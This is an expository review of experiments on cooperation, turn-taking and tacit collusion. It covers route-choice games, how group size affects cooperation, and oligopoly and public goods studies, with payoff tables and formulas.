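People responded to the extortionate program's behaviour even when they knew they were playing a machine. An earlier paper by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, reports that in the 500-round groups who knew, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 61 per cent after it had defected. But many evidently came to accept an unequal split from a machine.

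The people who didn't know had been told only that they would face a "fixed opponent", and it is unclear how they interpreted this. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people will give up money to avoid being treated unfairly by another person. In line with this, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) found in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* that purely selfish learning could not explain how people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma when fairness conflicted with earning more.

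An experimenter who studies punishment by telling players they face a program will therefore probably see less of it than if they played against people. The alternative is to keep human partners and have the computer occasionally reverse a player's choice, as Fudenberg and colleagues did, but that made people more forgiving.

### Choosing a method for 20 pairs

Twenty pairs are too few to sort players into six strategies from their choices alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette had about 44 players per treatment, who each played dozens of matches, and still could not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim. Players in the route game play only one long match and change strategy when they discover turn-taking, which violates the assumption that strategies stay the same.

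An announced program is the best choice for a study of this size, provided that it comes after the main match. The 20 pairs first play their 300 rounds with each other. Each person then plays five 20-round matches with a program that takes turns, misses one turn at an unpredictable point, makes up for it in the next round and goes back to taking turns. The instructions can explain turn-taking and say that the program will sometimes miss a turn, because the main match has already tested whether players discover turn-taking themselves. At ten seconds a round, this adds about 17 minutes.

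The player's next two choices after a missed turn reveal the strategy:

| Choices after the missed turn | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Side road, then freeway | Keeps alternating regardless |
| Freeway, then side road | Waits for the missed turn, then resumes |
| Freeway, then freeway | Has stopped taking turns |

If players make mistakes in 5 per cent of their choices, the most frequent pattern in the five matches will identify a player's strategy correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The share of the wider population using each strategy will remain uncertain. If 20 of the 40 players wait and then resume, the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from 34 to 66 per cent. It could be as wide as 27 to 73 per cent if people who learned the game together also respond alike.

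The experimenter should compare these responses with what happened after missed turns in the human matches. There may be only a few such cases, but they can show whether people are more patient with the program than with each other. The experimenter can also ask players in writing at the end what they would have done if their human partner had missed a turn. This takes almost no effort and can't affect the choices already made.

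Building strategies from rules is less suitable here, because only about 21 of the 40 players would remain if they passed the quiz at the same rate as Romero and Rosokha's players. Thinking aloud is useful in a pilot with a few extra people, since they may mention a strategy the experimenter hadn't considered. Anyone who wants to fit a list of strategies should include several forms of turn-taking, and first check that the method recovers the correct shares from 20 artificial pairs whose strategies are known. A method that fails this test won't recover the correct shares from the real pairs either.

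## What pairs can and cannot show about larger groups

Helbing and colleagues studied pairs to learn how drivers share roads, although real roads have far more than two drivers. Starting with so few players is reasonable, but much of what makes turn-taking possible in a pair changes when two more people join.

### The case for few players

In the route game, both members of a pair take the freeway at equilibrium, and the pair earns the most when only one of them does. Helbing and colleagues also had groups of four play, with these payoffs in points:

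| Drivers on the freeway | Each freeway driver | Each side-road driver | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −300 | −1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | −200 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | −100 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −300 | – | −1,200 |

At equilibrium in a group of four, three drivers take the freeway, one takes the side road, and everyone gets 0. A freeway driver who switched roads would get −100, and the side-road driver would get −300 by switching. The group earns the most when two drivers take each road, which averages 100 points per player, as in a pair. In both games the equilibrium and the best outcome differ by one driver, which is half of a pair but only a quarter of a group of four.

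This difference in shares shrinks as more drivers use the same roads. Let a₁ and a₂ be the payoffs on an empty freeway and an empty side road, and let b₁ and b₂ be the points each driver subtracts from the payoff of the road they use. Before rounding to whole drivers, the shares differ by (a₁ − a₂)/[2N(b₁ + b₂)] for N drivers, so doubling N halves the difference. Helbing and colleagues conclude that only experiments with a few players can show which of the two outcomes people approach.

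In the 18-player experiment by Selten and colleagues, six drivers take the side road at equilibrium and seven in the best outcome. The average number on the side road ranged from 5.85 to 6.17 across the 12 sessions, clearly nearer the equilibrium. But the best outcome would have earned each player only about 17 pfennigs more over the whole match, so the experiment can't show what large groups do when the gain from cooperation is larger.

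An experimenter could give a large group a stronger incentive by making payoffs depend on the share of drivers on each road instead of the number. Suppose the freeway pays 900 points minus 12 for each per cent of drivers on it, and the side road pays 100 minus 4 for each per cent on it. With four players, this is the same game as above. With 20 players, 15 take the freeway at equilibrium and 10 in the best outcome. But those 20 people would supply only one independent observation, instead of the ten they could supply as pairs.

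### Waiting for everyone to switch at once

For a pair with switching rates r₁ and r₂, the average wait for a cooperative episode is 2/(r₁r₂) rounds if the players act independently. For any even number of players N, the formula is

T = 2ᴺ × [(N/2)!]² / (N! × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N).

It gives the average wait until all the players change roads at the same time, half of them in each direction. With four players there are 16 combinations of directions, and in six of them two players move each way. If all four have the same switching rate r, the chance of an episode is therefore 3r⁴/8 in each round. These are the average waits in rounds:

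| Switching rate of every player | 2 players | 4 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 1,670 | 50,000 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 330 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 43 | 205 |

At a rate of 0.2, only about one in six groups of four would have an episode within 300 rounds. Each of the four players would need a rate of about 0.48 for the group to wait no longer for an episode than a pair does at 0.2.

The formula is probably too pessimistic about groups, because it counts only complete exchanges. Four players can also share the freeway by replacing one driver at a time. Ann and Ben use it first, then Ben and Carol, then Carol and Dan, then Dan and Ann, so each has two turns in four rounds. If two players are on each road and each switches independently with probability 0.2, a complete exchange happens about once in 625 rounds, but a one-for-one swap happens about once in ten. However, players may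 not notice such a swap, because the two who stay where they are get the same payoff as before and have no sign that anyone has moved.

### Punishment that hits bystanders

In a pair, a player who withdraws cooperation punishes the person who broke the arrangement. Suppose that in a group of four, Ann and Ben take the freeway in odd rounds and Carol and Dan in even rounds, until Ann stops leaving it. The table gives average points per round:

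| | Ann | Ben | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four take turns | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ann never leaves the freeway | 150 | 150 | −50 | −50 |
| Carol stays there too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol and Dan both stay there | −150 | −150 | −150 | −150 |

Ben gains as much as Ann without doing anything wrong, because he is now alone on the side road in even rounds and gets 0 instead of −100. Carol and Dan can tell from their payoffs that a third driver was on the freeway, but not who it was.

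If Carol withdraws, Ann loses her gain, but Ben loses just as much. If Dan withdraws as well, all four drivers meet on the freeway in odd rounds and everyone does worse than at equilibrium. Players who want to punish therefore have to agree on which of them will do it, but they can't talk. Costly punishment avoids this problem only if players can see who did what.

### Groups that had already learned in pairs

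In the route experiments, each group of four consisted of two pairs that had just played side by side, and only the groups in which all four players had learned to take turns succeeded. Stark and colleagues also report what the groups earned:

| Members who had learned | Groups | Groups that took turns | Average points per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −18.6 |
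| 0 | 2 | 0 | −35.2 |

The seven experienced groups started taking turns quickly and earned more per player than the pairs, who averaged 64 points over their whole match. The other five groups earned less than the 0 points they would have got at equilibrium. In separate experiments with newcomers, Helbing and colleagues found that groups of four rarely established turn-taking within 300 rounds, although they show one that did.

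All seven experienced groups succeeded and the other five failed. If experience made no difference, the seven successes would fall on exactly those groups only once in 792 random arrangements, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. But with only twelve groups, the success rates remain uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 59 to 100 per cent for the experienced groups and from 0 to 52 per cent for the others.

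In a group of four, a player could anonymously skip a turn on the side road and immediately gain 100 points, yet turn-taking lasted in all seven experienced groups. This supports the view of Stark and colleagues that failing to discover turn-taking is a bigger obstacle than being unwilling to do it, but only for people who had already shown they would cooperate.

The experienced groups may also have had less to coordinate than it seems. If each original pair keeps alternating, it always has one driver on each road, so the group of four is always split evenly without either pair needing to respond to the other. Helbing and colleagues chart one group whose members kept to patterns much like those they had used in their pairs.

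The same arithmetic may help explain why the mixed groups failed. If an experienced pair keeps alternating while the other two players stay on the freeway, there are always three drivers on it and everyone gets 0. The alternation gives the other two nothing, so they have no reason to copy it. To give them something, both experienced players would have to take the side road in the same round.

An experimenter could form each group from members of four different successful pairs to test whether people carry over an idea or only a habit. If these groups also succeeded quickly, the players must have adapted what they knew to new partners.

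### From 18 drivers to 90

Larger route experiments provide little evidence of turn-taking, but they gave players little reason to try it. Chmura and Pitz (2007), in *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour*, report follow-ups to the 18-player game with up to 90 students, who played for 100 rounds. They adjusted the payoffs to the size of the group, so the difference between equilibrium and the best split did not disappear. The table shows how many drivers took the side road:

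| Players | Sessions | At equilibrium | In the best split | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 36 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12.2 |
| 54 | 1 | 18 | 20 | 18.0 |
| 72 | 1 | 24 | 26 | 24.2 |
| 90 | 1 | 30 | 33 | 30.0 |

The averages stayed close to the equilibrium at every group size, even though the numbers fluctuated from round to round. This is good evidence that large groups find the equilibrium on average, but the experiments are poor evidence that large groups can't cooperate. The players did explore, since between 24 and 32 per cent of them changed roads in a typical round. But in the four larger groups the best split would have raised total earnings by only about 1 per cent, and the players did not know the payoff formulas.

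### Two firms collude, four rarely do

Experiments on markets offer a better test, because the players have more to gain from cooperating. In one common design, each player acts as a firm that chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Together, the firms earn the most if they all limit output, but each can gain by producing more. Economists call it collusion when firms limit output together, and tacit collusion when they do so without an agreement.

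Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets with two to five firms. Two firms sometimes colluded, three tended to produce the equilibrium amount, and four or five never colluded. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two experiments of their own and found that collusion was lower with three firms than with two, and lower still with four.

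More time helps pairs more than it helps larger groups. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) ran six two-firm and six four-firm markets for 1,200 four-second rounds, with the same players throughout. Three of the six pairs learned to sustain the most profitable output. None of the four-firm markets did so permanently, and their output stopped falling after about 600 rounds. With only six markets, the true success rate for four firms could still be as high as 46 per cent. But a group of four that has failed after 300 rounds would not necessarily succeed with more time.

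### Changing the number without changing the incentives

Adding firms to a market usually changes the payoffs too, so the number of players may not be what reduces collusion. In the standard four-firm market studied by Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, the gain from colluding was 0.64 times the extra profit from cheating, compared with 0.89 in the two-firm market. They also designed a version in which a firm's profit depends on the other firms' average output instead of their total. This kept the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms. The table gives output as a multiple of the equilibrium amount, averaged over 20 rounds:

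| | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 1.02 | – | 1.30 |
| Same incentives at every size | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The effect of group size on average output disappeared when the incentives stayed the same. But full collusion would have meant an average output figure of 0.63, so even the pairs hardly colluded, and there was little cooperation for a larger group to reduce. Individual players did choose collusive amounts more often in the two-firm markets, in 5.8 of the 20 rounds compared with 3.0 in the four-firm markets.

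Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also kept the incentives constant but found that cooperation fell steeply as groups grew. Players could change their choice at any moment in a prisoner's dilemma that ended at random, after a minute on average. Payoffs depended on the share of the other players who cooperated, so the continuation probability needed for an equilibrium with full cooperation was the same at every group size. In sessions where players could only cooperate or defect, the average cooperation rate was 57 per cent in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation.

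Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose that everyone plays either grim or always defect. Lasting cooperation then requires all N − 1 other players to choose grim, which has probability pᴺ⁻¹ if each does so independently with probability p. In the version where a lone defector gains as much as a lone cooperator loses, starting with cooperation pays if

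p ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1)).

Here δ is the chance that the match continues for another tenth of a second, which was 0.9983. The formula gives these break-even probabilities:

| Players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each other player must choose grim with probability | 0.2% | 4% | 12% | 28% | 45% |

The figures correctly predict that cooperation falls as groups grow, but they do not predict by how much. Even in a group of nine, the break-even probability is below one half, so cooperation is still risk dominant. Experience also widened the difference between group sizes. Between the first seven matches and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three, but did not rise in larger groups. These results come from only three sessions, in which the same people moved between groups of different sizes.

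The long random matches may explain why this experiment found a decline when the adjusted markets did not. They gave pairs time to build cooperation, so larger groups could then cooperate less than pairs did.

### When larger groups cooperate more

Public goods experiments show that cooperation doesn't always decline with group size. Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe work from 1988 in which Isaac and Walker found that contributions fell when groups grew from four to ten members and each member's return from a contributed token shrank. The decline disappeared when they kept that return constant. With a constant return, a token benefits more people in a larger group, while the contributor gives up the same amount.

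*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) compares two kinds of single-round game played online. In larger groups, people contributed more when the return per member was fixed, but cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory follow-up, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), proposes that cooperation rises with group size if the benefit each person gets from full cooperation grows steadily, and falls if that benefit stays constant. When the benefit grew at first and then levelled off, groups of intermediate size cooperated most.

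Repeated games also give mixed results. According to the review by Martínez-Martínez and Normann, Diederich and colleagues tested 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed more. Nosenzo and colleagues found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return per member was low, and less when it was high.

Turn-taking in the route game averages 100 points per player in both pairs and fours, so the game lacks the feature that helps large public goods groups. The difficulties of discovery, uncertainty and aiming punishment all suggest that larger groups will take turns less. Equilibrium theory predicts no change from pairs to fours, since a continuation probability of 1/3 is enough to sustain turn-taking in both. The threshold rises to about 0.72 in the 20-player version with payoffs based on shares. In that version, a driver who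 skips a turn on the side road gets 240 points instead of −100, because one extra car barely slows the freeway.

### From the laboratory to real roads and markets

The players in these experiments were mostly students. Those in the 18-player route game mainly studied law and economics in Bonn. People with more relevant experience may behave differently in the same game. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite an experiment by Waichman and colleagues in which two-firm markets colluded more often than three-firm ones, but the difference was not significant among managers.

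Real commuters also risk more than the one cent that an offer cost in the route experiment. At one trip a day, 300 rounds would take more than a working year, during which people move house, change jobs and run into roadworks. Helbing and colleagues therefore don't expect turn-taking to emerge by itself in real traffic. They propose a navigation system that recommends the faster road to each driver in turn and charges drivers who take it out of turn. Their experiments make it plausible that drivers would accept such a system, but they did not test one.

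The ban on communication probably makes cooperation look harder than it often is. Talking helps larger groups as well as pairs like those Sibly and colleagues studied. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that communication raised profits in price-setting markets with any number of firms. This may be why real cartels can be larger than laboratory results suggest. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that the European Commission's merger decisions and the experiments both pointed to tacit collusion mainly between two firms of similar size, but that pattern concerns firms that collude without talking to each other.

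The players in the route experiments could not leave. A real driver who is tired of giving way can travel earlier or take the train, and a firm can close. The option to leave could protect cooperation, because someone who exploits others may soon have nobody left to exploit, but it could also end an attempt at cooperation before it succeeds. The five groups of four that never learned to take turns lost points on average, so their members would have done better to leave if leaving had scored 0 points.
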